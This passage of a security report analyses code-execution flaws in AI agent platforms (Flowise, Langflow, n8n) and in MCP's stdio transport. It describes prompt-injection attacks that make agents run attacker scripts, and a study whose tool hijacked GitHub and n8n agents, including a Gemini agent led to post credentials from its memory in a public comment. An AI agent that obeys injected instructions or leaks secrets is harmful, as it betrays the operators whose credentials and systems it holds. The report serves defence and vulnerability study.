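const refused = ['PATH', 'LD_LIBRARY_PATH',
                 'DYLD_LIBRARY_PATH', 'NODE_OPTIONS']

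// from 3.1.3: pass on only the names the administrator lists
const permitted = readList('CUSTOM_MCP_ALLOWED_ENV_VARS')
```

This allowlist should work better than the one for programs. A variable such as the shop's tracking token has a narrow purpose, and an administrator can approve it without also approving everything npm can do. Approving a variable that changes how Node or npm behaves, however, recreates the problem with the program allowlist.

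The rest of the design hasn't changed. Flowise's configuration page still lists stdio as the default and the same five launchers as permitted programs. It recommends the web-based alternative, `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL=sse`, for production, so a default installation uses the option that the developers advise against. The page also correctly warns that switching off the checks "allows arbitrary command execution", but the bypasses in the table all worked with the checks on.

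Flowise Cloud, the company's own hosted service, has stdio disabled and was not vulnerable to Obsidian Security's attack. Flowise evidently decided that customers shouldn't start programs on its machines. Companies that host Flowise for their own staff have much the same reason to disable stdio, but they have to change the setting themselves.

### How an imported flow could start a program

The bypasses described so far require someone with an account to write malicious settings. Obsidian Security found a way for an outsider to get an honest employee to add such settings.

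An exported flow contains each connector's settings, including the program that a Custom MCP connector starts. An attacker can publish a seemingly useful flow, such as a ready-made support bot, and put their own program in the connector's settings.

The shop's employee downloads the file and loads it into Flowise to see how it works. Flowise draws the blocks on the canvas and starts the program named in the file to fill the "Available Actions" menu. By the time the employee sees the diagram, the attacker's code may already have read every credential stored on the platform.

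The researchers tested this on Flowise 3.1.2 with a file containing a single connector. Importing the file created a marker file on the server and opened a remote command session to the researchers' machine. Flowise showed no confirmation prompt beforehand.

Each step looks harmless by itself. A menu that loads its own choices saves the user a click, and with a web-based MCP server it would only send a request to an address. With stdio, however, loading the menu runs software. Developers could fix this step and keep stdio by having the canvas display the imported blocks with an empty menu, show which program the connector would start, and wait until the user agrees.

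Authentication and authorisation do not stop this attack, because the request comes from an employee who has logged in and is allowed to import flows. The attacker, who chose the program, never contacts the server before it runs.

### OX Security's case against the protocol

In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* argued that flaws like these result from a fault in MCP itself. It attributed as many as 200,000 vulnerable installations to one design decision in the official kits.

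The argument in OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* starts from the premise that the kits, in every programming language, turn a configuration directly into a running command. This premise is correct, and the code that Cantina reproduces confirms it for Python and TypeScript. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers say much the same in their security policy, which explains that the client starts the MCP server and that both may have equivalent rights. It adds that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious MCP server can already run code "by virtue of being run". The policy assumes that somebody has chosen the program well, and doesn't settle what should happen when a stranger chooses it.

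OX predicts that developers will build a settings form, pass what users type to the kit, and not realise that they have given those users control of the server. In ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers say that "developers are not security engineers" and that nobody can expect tens of thousands of them to find the danger independently.

The evidence for this is fairly good. OX lists vulnerabilities in ten products, and in eight of them an attacker can trigger the program launch through a web interface or a user-supplied configuration. The other two fit this pattern less well. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, the attack worked by prompt injection, and in DocsGPT an attacker intercepted the traffic and changed the transport type. The list shows that separate teams made the same mistake, but not how common the mistake is, because it leaves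 out the teams that avoided it.

The last step is that a change at the root would protect every product at once. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that takes OX's side, sets out the four changes that the company proposed:

- The kits would start only programs declared in a manifest, a file that describes an approved tool, and would no longer accept any command as text.
- They would block high-risk programs by default.
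- Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using stdio with arguments that can vary.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by developers with a verified identity.

The second proposal has the same weakness as Flowise's list. The kits would have to permit npx, Python and Docker to keep most local MCP servers working, and an attacker could then use them too. The dangerous mode would at least make developers aware of the risk. But a Custom MCP connector is meant to accept varying commands, so Flowise's developers would have had to switch the mode on to offer it.

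Manifests are more promising, because an approved manifest could lock in the package and its arguments as well as the launcher. The protection depends on who may approve a manifest, since a flow author who can add one as easily as a command can still choose any program. The promise of instant protection is also overstated, because each product would have to adopt the new version of the kit, and OX's list includes products whose maintainers had not yet released a fix.

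### Anthropic's answer and the lesson from Flowise

OX addressed its demands to Anthropic, which had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

OX reports that Anthropic called stdio a secure default and said developers are responsible for filtering the input. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* cautions that this wording comes from OX. Anthropic itself had put only the word "expected" on record, and it did not reply to VentureBeat. The article also gives the best technical defence of Anthropic's position, which is that a filter inside stdio would either break the transport or move the attack one layer down.

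The history of Flowise is good evidence for this defence. Flowise blocked unknown programs, but attackers could still use the permitted ones. When it then blocked flags for those programs, attackers could get the same result with environment variables.

In *Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) & Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625)*, OX Security argues that Anthropic can't reasonably leave input filtering to all developers if even careful ones fail at it. The company says that Flowise and Upsonic, another AI product, had both recognised the risk and filtered their users' input as Anthropic recommends. Both allowed only certain programs and refused special characters, but OX got past both filters through the programs' arguments.

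This is a strong objection to the advice to filter input, but a weaker argument for moving the filter into the kits, because a list of safe commands maintained by Anthropic would have to permit the same launchers and would face the same attacks. For users of these products, OX itself recommends isolation, authentication, and disabling stdio where nobody needs it, and it hardly mentions filtering. A platform's developers or administrators can take all three measures without a change to MCP.

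Under Obsidian Security's test, stdio becomes a vulnerability when a less trusted person, or a file from an untrusted source, can influence which program a more trusted machine launches and no safeguard intervenes. The safeguard can be a check on the person's rights, isolation of the program, or explicit approval by the user. The test doesn't depend on the quality of a filter.

### Five cases

On a user's own laptop, the positions hardly conflict. The user owns the machine, picks the program, and could start it from a command window anyway, so a filter in the kit would not protect them from anyone. The package itself may still be malicious, but Obsidian Security regards this as the ordinary risk of installing software from a public library.

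When a single-user tool is hosted without a login, it is harder to judge whether letting connector settings start a program is a vulnerability. GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Langchain-Chatchat and Jaaz are web applications designed mainly for one person on one computer. All four have CVE identifiers for this behaviour, but their maintainers considered it normal for a local tool and did not plan to fix it. Obsidian Security calls such cases debatable and expects users who open these tools to a network to add their own protection.

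Its rule leads to a firmer answer. Once strangers can open the settings page, they can choose what the server launches, and none of the three safeguards is in place. The maintainers distribute these tools as web services, so they should expect some users to put them online, though they can fairly reply that those users created the situation. These tools are also OX's best evidence against leaving the matter to developers, because their developers looked at the problem and declined to act.

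Under this rule, a platform where several people share one server clearly has a vulnerability if ordinary accounts can configure stdio. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to give staff access to many language models, had this fault. The keys of low-privilege internal users could reach a function that ran commands. The developers fixed this by requiring the administrator role. LiteLLM can still start programs, but only for administrators, who already control the platform.

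OX includes LiteLLM among the products that inherited a flaw from MCP, although the repair needed no change to MCP. The kits couldn't have made this check, because they receive only a program's name and arguments, not the account that supplied them or that account's role. Only the platform has that information, which is the best reason for making its developers responsible for the check.

A role check would not have been enough for the imported flow, because the person who imports it may well be an administrator. This case needs isolation or a meaningful approval step. OX's manifests could have helped most here. If Flowise could start only tools the shop had approved beforehand, a stranger's file could specify one of those tools but not introduce a new program.

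The remaining case is a change to the settings that the user approved. OX found that prompt injection could make coding assistants add a new MCP server to their own configuration, which the assistant's software would then start. OX lists Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI as vulnerable. Only the attack on Windsurf required no action from the user. Obsidian Security reports that Windsurf was also the only one to acknowledge and fix the problem.

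The others ask for consent before the configuration changes, so Obsidian Security doesn't count them as vulnerable. It compares the approval to marking a project as trusted in Claude Code, which also allows commands in the project's files to run. The comparison holds if users understand what they are agreeing to. They can judge the risk if a dialogue names the program and warns that it will run, but they can hardly do so if it only asks to update a settings file. Loading a shared flow in Flowise is even weaker consent, because nothing on the screen mentions a program before it starts.

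## Code steps without a login check or a working sandbox

Parsing connector settings as data was enough to stop code injection in Flowise, but agent builders also offer steps meant to run the user's own code. The shop's employee might add a few lines of Python that make the delivery company's dates readable, or a short expression that puts the customer's first name at the top of an email. A platform has to execute this code to offer the feature, so safety depends on who can submit code and what the code can reach.

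### The two boundaries

One boundary authenticates the user and checks that they are authorised to write code. The other is a sandbox, which should give the employee's date-conversion code access only to the date.

The login check and the sandbox each limit the damage when the other fails. If an attacker steals an employee's password, only the sandbox still protects the server. The login check limits how many people can exploit a flaw in the sandbox.

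A repair restores one of these boundaries if the rule then holds for every request, whatever it contains. Other repairs, such as Flowise's flag checks, block only the input or route that a researcher reported.

### How a syntax check came to execute Python

Langflow's blocks are Python code that users can edit. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature", available to anyone who logs in. By design, Langflow did not sandbox this code, so the login was the only protection.

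Sunkavally, of the security company Horizon3.ai, wanted to know what an outsider could do on a server with the login switched on. A few minutes of reading the source code turned up `/api/v1/validate/code`, an address that accepted Python from anyone, with or without an account. Its job was to check a user's code for errors. It had no need to run that code, and its developers had evidently tried to avoid doing so. The check had three steps:

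1. It parsed the text into a syntax tree, a structured outline of a program, and picked out the import statements and function definitions.
2. It tried to import each module that the code named, to see whether the module existed.
3. It compiled each function definition and passed it to `exec()`, which runs Python code.

The last step looks harmless because defining a function is different from calling it. Python leaves the body of a function alone until something calls the function, but it evaluates some other parts of the definition immediately. In this example, Python does the multiplication as soon as it executes the definition, even if nothing ever calls `remind`:

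```python
def remind(customer, days=7 * 2):
    send_reminder(customer, days)
```

A default value such as `7 * 2` can be any expression, including one that starts a program. So can a decorator, a line above a function that usually wraps it in another function. Sunkavally put the attacker's instructions in a decorator, and another researcher later used a default value. The validator also returned its error messages to the caller, so an instruction written to end in an error could return its own output. In Sunkavally's example, that output included the name and password of the superuser, Langflow's administrator account.

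Two other attempts failed because a harmful import would have required a file already on the server, and overwriting existing functions had no effect. The validator was fairly close to safe, which may help explain why the fault had been there since Langflow's earliest versions, about two years before.

Version 1.3.0, released on 31 March 2025, put the address behind the login. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function (CWE-306), and NVD adds code injection (CWE-94). The update fixed only the missing authentication at this one address, and the validator still executed whatever code a logged-in user sent.

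Sunkavally saw little harm in that, because logged-in users could already run code elsewhere in Langflow, and wondered why the product distinguished superusers from regular users. That description of the design is fair, but the design also meant that any later flaw in the login would give a stranger control of the whole server.

### The validator after the repair

In January 2026 the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's vulnerability reporting programme, published CVE-2026-0768, which concerns the same validator. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), an attacker can run code as root without logging in. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2026-0768* (2026) lists Langflow 1.4.2 as affected, although that version already had the login check from 1.3.0.

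Neither record explains how an attacker gets past that check, but the likely route is automatic login, a Langflow setting that signs visitors in without a password. Six months later, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, described the combination of automatic login and code validation as CVE-2026-9198. In IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026), the attacker gets a superuser token from the automatic login and then sends it to the validator. On installations with automatic login, the 2025 repair had only added one request to the attack.

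IBM gave the validator's own behaviour a separate identifier, CVE-2026-8481. According to the description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026), the validator in versions up to 1.10.0 ran any logged-in user's code without a sandbox and with the full rights of the server process.

Version 1.10.1 finally changed the validator itself. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* compares the old and new code, which in simplified form look like this:

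```python
# through 1.10.0
code_obj = compile(definition, "<string>", "exec")
exec(code_obj, exec_globals)

# from 1.10.1
compile(definition, "<string>", "exec")
```

The `"exec"` argument to `compile()` only specifies the kind of code being compiled, and nothing runs. The validator still finds syntax errors. The developers also added an automated test that confirms default values are not evaluated.

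This repair is much better than the one in 1.3.0 because it works for every input, no matter who sends the request. It took a long time to arrive. The Zero Day Initiative submitted its report in July 2025, and *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768 by September 2026. The repair also didn't change the rest of Langflow's design, so components still run as ordinary Python when a flow runs.

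Resecurity discusses the fix under another identifier, CVE-2026-0770, and gives 1.7.3 as the last affected version. IBM's range of affected versions extends to 1.10.0, which fits the date of the code change better.

### A session that other websites could borrow

CVE-2025-34291, which Obsidian Security reported in December 2025, let an attacker's website steal the session of a user who had logged in to Langflow. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's replies. A server can relax this rule through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), headers that specify which other websites may read its replies. Langflow versions up to 1.6.9 let any website read their replies and allowed requests to carry the user's login. Langflow also configured the cookie that renews a session so that browsers would attach it to requests from other sites.

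An attacker could get into Langflow if a logged-in employee opened a hostile page in the same browser. A script on the page sent Langflow a request to renew the session, the browser attached the employee's cookie, and the script read the new access token from the reply. With the token, the attacker could use Langflow's ordinary code features. The request could also reach a server with no public address, because it came from the employee's browser inside the company's network.

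The login check failed here even though every token it accepted was valid. To fix this, Langflow would have to accept requests only from websites that the administrator has named. The published range of affected versions stops at 1.6.9, but IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026), a bulletin on versions up to 1.10.0, still describes defaults that accepted requests with credentials from any website. Whatever changed after 1.6.9, a default installation could still send a token to a hostile page.

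### Automatic login and its incomplete repairs

Automatic login suits one person who runs Langflow on their own computer. On a shared server, it logs in everyone who can open the page as the superuser. IBM reports in its bulletin on CVE-2026-9103 that the tokens were valid for 365 days, so one visit could give an attacker access for a year.

Between July and October 2026, IBM published a series of repairs to automatic login and to related checks that mistook strangers for the superuser.

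| Repaired in | Fault in earlier versions |
|---|---|
| 1.10.1 | Any caller could obtain a superuser token from the automatic login |
| 1.10.2 | Langflow had a superuser account with a hard-coded password |
| 1.11.2 | Langflow treated some MCP callers without credentials as the superuser |
| 1.13.0 | An earlier repair of the automatic login was incomplete |

With automatic login on, Langflow creates a superuser account whose name and password are the same on every installation. Turning the setting off should remove the account, but according to Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, the removal failed once the account had a recorded login, and automatic login recorded one during normal use. An administrator who had followed the usual advice and turned the setting off could therefore still have a superuser account with a publicly known password. A bulletin on hard-coded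 credentials from IBM (2026), which probably concerns the same flaw, lists 1.10.2 as the fixed version.

Accounts differ on when automatic login was the default. IBM says it was enabled by default in versions up to 1.10.0. Safe Security's *CVE-2026-9198* limits that default to versions before 1.5 and describes later ones as exploitable only if an administrator switched the setting on. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) cites the source code of version 1.12.8, where the setting is on, next to a warning that it "should only be used in development environments". Packaging may explain part of the disagreement, since the official Docker image of 1.10.0 ships with automatic login off. For administrators of older versions, checking the value of `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN` on their own server is safer than relying on any of these accounts.

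Version 1.13.0 turns automatic login off by default. Earlier fixes blocked particular ways of abusing the setting but left it on by default. The new default restores the login check on installations that keep it. An administrator can presumably still remove the check by turning automatic login back on.

### What MCP has to do with the October 2026 pair

IBM's bulletin for Langflow 1.13.0, published on 28 October 2026, covers four flaws in Langflow's own code. Attackers can exploit two of them without an account. CVE-2026-93680 lets a caller bypass security restrictions because of improper authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets a caller run arbitrary code. Both affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, and IBM offers no workaround.

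The Hacker News quotes IBM's bulletin as calling one flaw "unauthenticated remote code execution exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration" and another "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", but it is unclear which CVE number each phrase describes. The first phrase probably refers to CVE-2026-110186, because it is the only one of the four flaws that lets an unauthenticated attacker run code, and the second to CVE-2026-93680. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) also divides the two phrases between the two critical flaws.

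MCP may be involved in both, however. A public testing module for CVE-2026-93680 connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials, opens a session and lists the available tools, but doesn't run any code on the server. Its author tested it on Langflow 1.8.4 with automatic login switched on.

In these cases Langflow acts as the MCP server and offers its flows as tools to outside applications. Tool enumeration is the request for the list of tools, and IBM doesn't explain how this request can run code. Langflow may process parts of a stored flow to describe it. A different IBM bulletin, *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities*, includes a flaw in the function `create_input_schema_from_dict`. Building a schema can therefore lead to code execution in Langflow, but there is no evidence that this function is involved in the October flaw.

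Attackers reach the server through MCP, but the fault is in Langflow's checks on that route. MCP only recommends authentication for its web transport, and Langflow's developers had already repaired their own authentication several times. IBM's *Unauthenticated Cross-User MCP Resource Access and Tool Execution* reports that strangers could list and run other users' tools with superuser rights. The affected projects used OAuth, a standard for granting access without sharing a password. GCVE's *CVE-2026-8446* (2026) records another bypass for OAuth projects, in Langflow versions up to 1.10.3.

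In August 2026 the gap was in projects with the authentication type "none", the default. According to IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*, the check contained a set of types that require an API key, and "none" was missing from it. When a feature called MCP Composer was on, Langflow then treated a caller without credentials as the superuser. IBM itself described this as an incomplete fix of an earlier repair. The faulty logic, in simplified form, and a safer design look like this:

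```python
# faulty: a type missing from the list needs no key
if project.auth_type in TYPES_THAT_NEED_A_KEY:
    user = user_for_key(request)
else:
    user = superuser

# safer: no valid key, no access
user = user_for_key(request)
if user is None:
    refuse(request)
```

Every omission from the list in the faulty version gives a stranger the highest rights on the server, whereas an omission in the safer version would at worst lock out a legitimate user, who would report the problem. A project meant to be public could have its own account with very few rights.

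In the October pair, CVE-2026-93680 was a failure to check the user. CVE-2026-110186 lacked both that check and a working sandbox, so a stranger could submit a request and run code without confinement. The new default in 1.13.0 restores the login for new installations, but IBM hasn't described the code changes in enough detail to show whether they cover every MCP request. The Hacker News notes that the bulletin also leaves unclear whether servers with automatic login turned off were vulnerable. Turning it off is therefore no substitute for the update.

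Before updating, administrators who have relied on automatic login must set up the existing account to use a password. Langflow warns that reinstalling to regain access can delete flows. Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), published on 3 December, describes a flaw that lets a logged-in user read or alter data without authorisation because user storage and flow storage shared one set of names. Version 1.13.1 separates them, so administrators should install that version or a later one.

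### Langflow's partial limits on code

Langflow has added restrictions to some of its code features, which give it a partial sandbox. Its Python Interpreter component has an allowlist of modules that the code may import, by default only `math`. According to IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection*, the developers overlooked Python's built-in functions. When a program calls `exec()` without specifying which built-in functions the code may use, Python supplies all of them, including those that import modules and open files. The allowlist therefore had no effect, and with automatic login on, a stranger could run any Python code through the component.

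The missing line would have given the code an empty set of built-in functions. Adding it closes the reported gap but still leaves a weak sandbox, because Python code can often reach the same functions through ordinary objects.

Other controls determine whether a component may run. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* lists several that failed before version 1.11.0. An optional mode allowed only trusted templates, which Langflow recognised by a hash, a short value calculated from the code. Langflow compared only part of the hash, so an attacker could construct harmful code that matched a trusted template on that part. Comparing the whole hash would again restrict the mode to trusted templates. A scanner that searched the syntax tree for dangerous code also missed some, as filters for harmful input tend to do.

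The same bulletin lists a repeat of the 2025 validator flaw. Langflow's Agentic Assistant uses a language model to write components, and it validated the generated code by executing it before the user had approved anything. Another flaw in the assistant, CVE-2026-110193, followed in October. It let someone with a low-privileged account make the assistant generate or submit a component that ran operating system commands.

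Administrators can also forbid custom components. IBM found that one component, PythonFunction, lacked the check that enforces this policy. A logged-in user could pass code to it through a channel that filtered out only fields named exactly "code".

All of these controls except the interpreter's allowlist are meant to keep harmful code from starting, but they don't restrict code once it is running. That code has the same permissions as the Langflow process. A sandbox would restrict all code, whether or not it had been approved.

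### How n8n expressions escaped their context

n8n has a login and also tries to confine what its users write. In a connector's field, a flow author can place an expression between double curly brackets, and n8n replaces it with a value when the flow runs. In the support bot's email, `{{ $json.firstName }}` would insert the customer's first name. Expressions are JavaScript, so they can also do sums or reformat a date.

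n8n evaluates them inside its own process. Before running an expression, it rewrites the names in it so that JavaScript looks them up in a prepared set of values, the expression context. The context contains the customer's data and harmless stand-ins for dangerous objects. One of these is `process`, the Node.js object through which injected code could start programs in Flowise. An expression that asks for `process` should receive only the stand-in.

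CVE-2025-68613, published in December 2025, allowed expressions to bypass the stand-in for `process` by using the JavaScript keyword `this`. The keyword usually refers to the object a function belongs to, but in a function that belongs to no object, it can refer to the global object, which contains the real `process`. An expression containing such a function could therefore leave the context and start programs with n8n's rights. The attacker needed an account that could edit flows.

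In this case the login check worked but the sandbox failed. n8n's fix, in versions 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0, rewrites functions so that `this` refers to a harmless object. This closed one way out of the sandbox, but expressions still ran in the same process as the real objects, and the protection still depended on rewriting every dangerous reference correctly. In January 2026 JFrog published another escape, CVE-2026-1470, which used JavaScript's outdated `with` statement to change how names are looked up.

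CVE-2026-27577 followed in February. n8n's rewriting code needs a rule for each grammatical position in which a name can appear in JavaScript, and it lacked a rule for one of them. When `process` appeared in that position, n8n left the name unchanged, and JavaScript resolved it to the real object. The attacker again needed permission to create or edit flows. The fix added the missing rule, which blocked another input but left the design unchanged.

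A stronger sandbox would evaluate expressions in a separate environment that has no `process` object, so a missed name would produce an error. This would probably be slower, because n8n would have to copy data into that environment and back for expressions throughout a flow.

### When a form entry becomes an expression

Requiring an account helps only if people without accounts can't supply expressions. n8n's Form node publishes a web form that anyone can fill in, and n8n normally treats the answers as data. Because of CVE-2026-27493, n8n could evaluate an answer as an expression.

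Suppose the shop replaces its chat window with a form that asks for the customer's name on the first page and thanks the customer by name on the second. The flow author writes the thank-you text with an expression that inserts the name, and starts the text with an equals sign, which n8n uses to mark a field as an expression. According to OSV's *n8n has Unauthenticated Expression Evaluation via Form Node* (2026), this made n8n evaluate the field twice.

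The first evaluation replaces the author's expression with the customer's answer, as intended. The result still begins with an equals sign, so n8n evaluates it again, this time with the customer's text in it. An ordinary name passes through unchanged, but if the customer has typed an expression that adds two and two, the thank-you page shows 4 instead of a name. Researchers call this second-order injection, because the text is harmless when it enters the program and becomes code at a later step.

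The check on who may supply code failed here, because a customer with no account could supply an expression that only a flow author should be able to write. A working sandbox would still have limited the damage. According to OSV, the injected expression could reach only the data in the expression context, and running code on the server required a separate escape. CVE-2026-27577 was such an escape, and n8n fixed both flaws in versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1.

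| | Form flaw alone (CVE-2026-27493) | Sandbox flaw alone (CVE-2026-27577) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Anyone who can open a suitable form | A user who can edit flows | Anyone who can open a suitable form |
| What the attacker reaches | Data available to expressions | Everything the n8n process can reach | Everything the n8n process can reach |

In the combined attack, a stranger enters an expression as their name on the form's first page. The second evaluation runs it. Because the rule that would change the name `process` is missing, the expression starts a program on the server. The attacker then has the same rights as n8n, which can decrypt the shop's stored passwords.

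n8n considers a suitable form unlikely. It argues that a flow author has no practical reason to type the extra equals sign and would notice it, because the page doesn't display the text as intended. An attacker would also have to know about the form or find it by chance. The first point is convincing, and it probably makes vulnerable forms rare. The second is weaker, since public forms are easy to find and a harmless sum in the name field is enough to test one.

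Before updating, an administrator could look for forms with this fault or disable the Form and Form Trigger nodes, though n8n warns that these measures don't remove the whole risk. The lasting fix is to evaluate the author's text once and treat the customer's answer as data from then on. If n8n's fix does this for every form field, an attacker who finds another escape from the expression context will again need an account that can edit flows.

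## Attacks that arrive through the model or a third-party tool

The flaw in n8n's forms let a stranger's text run as code. A stranger's text can also reach a connector through the model. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker writes something the model will read, and the model then requests a tool call that the shop did not want. The attacker never sees or changes the connector's settings. The server can't easily detect the attack because the harmful request looks like any other tool call.

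An attacker's text can come from anything the model reads. In the support bot, that includes the customer's message, a delivery note stored with the order, and the reply from the parcel-tracking tool. The person chatting with the bot may therefore be a victim rather than the attacker.

### Misused tools and executed output

Suppose a customer persuades a shop's support bot to email them somebody else's order details. The database connector runs a valid query, the email connector sends a valid email, and none of the software malfunctions. The attacker can use the shop's credentials to do anything the bot's tools allow, but nothing more.

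Some connectors execute the model's output as code. If the bot's model wrote Python that the server ran, the same customer could try to get the model to write a script that reads the platform's stored passwords. Such a script would have the same access as the server process, including to systems for which the shop never gave the bot a tool.

When a tool's purpose is to run commands or free-form database queries, normal use means executing code passed as its argument. If a flow author attaches such a tool to a public bot, anyone who can steer the model can run commands or queries.

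### How Flowise's CSV agent came to run a customer's code

Flowise's CSV agent answers questions about a CSV file, which is a table stored as plain text. The shop could load its delivery prices and let customers ask which parcels cost less than ten euros to send. To answer, the model writes a short Python script that searches the table, and Flowise runs the script.

The advisory on CVE-2026-41264, an early flaw in this agent, describes the process in version 3.0.13. As reproduced by OSV, it has five steps:

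1. Flowise reads the file and extracts the column names and data types.
2. It puts these into a prompt, adds the customer's question, and asks the model for Python code only.
3. The model returns a script.
4. A function searches the script for forbidden patterns, such as an import of any module other than the data-analysis libraries pandas and numpy.
5. If the function finds none, Flowise runs the script in Pyodide, a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript program.

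All three safeguards meant to protect the server from the customer failed. The prompt included instructions not to import modules or touch files, but the customer's question came after them in the same prompt and could contradict them. The pattern for imports matched only the first name after "import", so a script could name pandas first and a forbidden module second.

Pyodide, the last barrier, by default gives Python code a bridge to the JavaScript around it. A browser limits what a script can do with that bridge, but on a Flowise server the bridge leads to Node.js, which can read files and start programs, as INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains in its entry on a related flaw.

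Flowise fixed CVE-2026-41264 in version 3.1.0, and the advisory appeared on 21 April 2026. Two days later, Flowise received a report of another flaw in the same agent, CVE-2026-70477. Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) credits the report to Dre Cura of TrendAI Research. The vendor's text, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026), lists 3.1.1 as the tested version and describes the same sequence, in which the model writes a malicious script, the script passes the blocklist, and Pyodide runs it without a sandbox. The attacker needs no account, only a way to send messages to a flow that contains a CSV agent. All versions before 3.1.3 are affected.

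In simplified form, the faulty design and a safer one look like this:

```python
# faulty: search the script, then run it inside the platform
script = ask_model(columns, question)
if not has_forbidden_pattern(script):
    run_in_platform_process(script)

# safer: run it where there is nothing else to reach
script = ask_model(columns, question)
run_in_isolated_container(script, files=[price_list])
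```

The advisories disagree about the cause. Zero Day Initiative attributes it to insufficient cleaning of the untrusted text that goes into the prompt, while the advisory on the earlier flaw cites the lack of a proper sandbox. The second diagnosis is more useful because it also covers an attack that involves no prompt injection, which cleaning the customer's question would not stop. In that attack, a logged-in user could point the flow at their own server instead of a real model, and the server could return any script.

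In a related advisory, OSV similarly criticizes the original patch and its follow-up for relying entirely on the pattern search, which attackers could get around. The same search also protected Flowise's Airtable agent, which answers questions about tables in Airtable, an online database service. In another advisory, OSV describes an attack on that agent through malicious instructions in a table's column names. An employee could set off such an attack by asking an innocent question about a table that a supplier had shared.

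An attacker could exploit the flaw in INCIBE's entry, CVE-2026-69264, without a model. A user with permission to edit flows could hide code in the CSV file setting, which Flowise inserted into its start-up script for Pyodide. The pattern search did not check that script. Once the flow was public, any visitor's request would run the hidden code.

Version 3.1.3 fixes both this flaw and CVE-2026-70477. GitLab doesn't describe what changed in the CSV agent, so administrators who don't need the agent have good reason to keep it out of public flows even after updating. They could also overlook the Zero Day Initiative's September advisory by mistaking it for the one from June, *FlowiseAI Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), which has almost the same title and an identical description of the fault. The June advisory concerns a report from February, so it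 probably covers CVE-2026-41264.

### Hijacked workflows on GitHub and n8n

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) measured how often outsiders could take over agents inside automated workflows. Most of its material came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs when something happens in a code repository. Many software projects now use it to have an agent answer bug reports or review proposed changes, and anyone can file a bug report on a public project.

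The study collected 112,568 workflows from 55,684 active GitHub repositories and all 9,154 templates in n8n's public gallery. Its program, JAW, first checks whether an outsider's action can reach an agent. It then runs a private copy of the workflow with markers in the outsider's text to trace where that text ends up in the prompt. Next it tests the agent's tools to find which calls the software will carry out. Finally, a language model writes an attack text and revises it after each failure.

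The researchers gave the test copies fake secrets, and JAW counted a theft only when a secret appeared somewhere an outsider could read it, such as a public comment. Other attacks counted only if they had a concrete effect, such as a changed database or the output of a command. JAW could use a language model to help decode a disguised secret, but not to judge whether an attack had worked.

| Platform | Workflows or templates examined | Hijacked | Share | Shared components involved |
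|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 112,568 | 4,174 | 3.7% | 15 actions |
| n8n | 9,154 | 8 | 0.09% | 2 nodes |

Both shares are low partly because the researchers started from all workflows, including those without an agent. Eight hijacked templates would still be only about 0.13% of the 6,003 n8n flows that Tang and colleagues studied, though the two teams collected their data separately.

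The GitHub figure is larger partly because projects reuse each other's components. A flaw in one popular action counts once for every workflow that depends on it, and fixing that action can protect all of them.

Fendley and colleagues describe two of the eight n8n templates. One lets users chat with a PostgreSQL database, and an attacker could use the chat to run their own queries. The other is a cybersecurity assistant on Telegram that had n8n's tool for executing commands, so a message could lead to commands being run on the server. Neither template had any protection in its prompt or its code. In both, the attacker used a tool for its intended purpose, and the template's author had made that tool available to strangers.

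Eight is a minimum for the public gallery, since JAW stops after a set number of attempts and can miss an attack that exists. The count is weak evidence about private flows, because a company may add an approval step to a template before using it, or attach more powerful tools. The two n8n templates ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and a newer one might respond differently to the same text.

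In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran JAW on nine combinations of workflow and model, using three GitHub workflows. It succeeded in all nine, after an average of two to six rounds. A reduced version that had to guess what triggers the agent, how the prompt is worded and which restrictions apply to the tools succeeded in only one. This is relevant to anyone who copies a public template, because the template gives an attacker much of this information in advance.

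Defences did not always stop these attacks. Google's official action for running its Gemini coding agent labelled outsiders' text as untrusted and limited the agent to a few commands, mainly for reading files. JAW disguised its instructions as a routine diagnosis in a bug report. The agent then used the permitted commands to read credentials from its own process's memory and posted them in a comment. Google has fixed the flaw, which resembles the weakness in Flowise's list of permitted programs.

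The repositories JAW could hijack included those for Langflow and MCP's reference servers. These results concern how the projects handle contributions on GitHub, and don't mean that installed copies of Langflow have the flaw. Users would be at risk if an attacker stole a credential that allowed changes to the project's code.

### Descriptions that mislead the model

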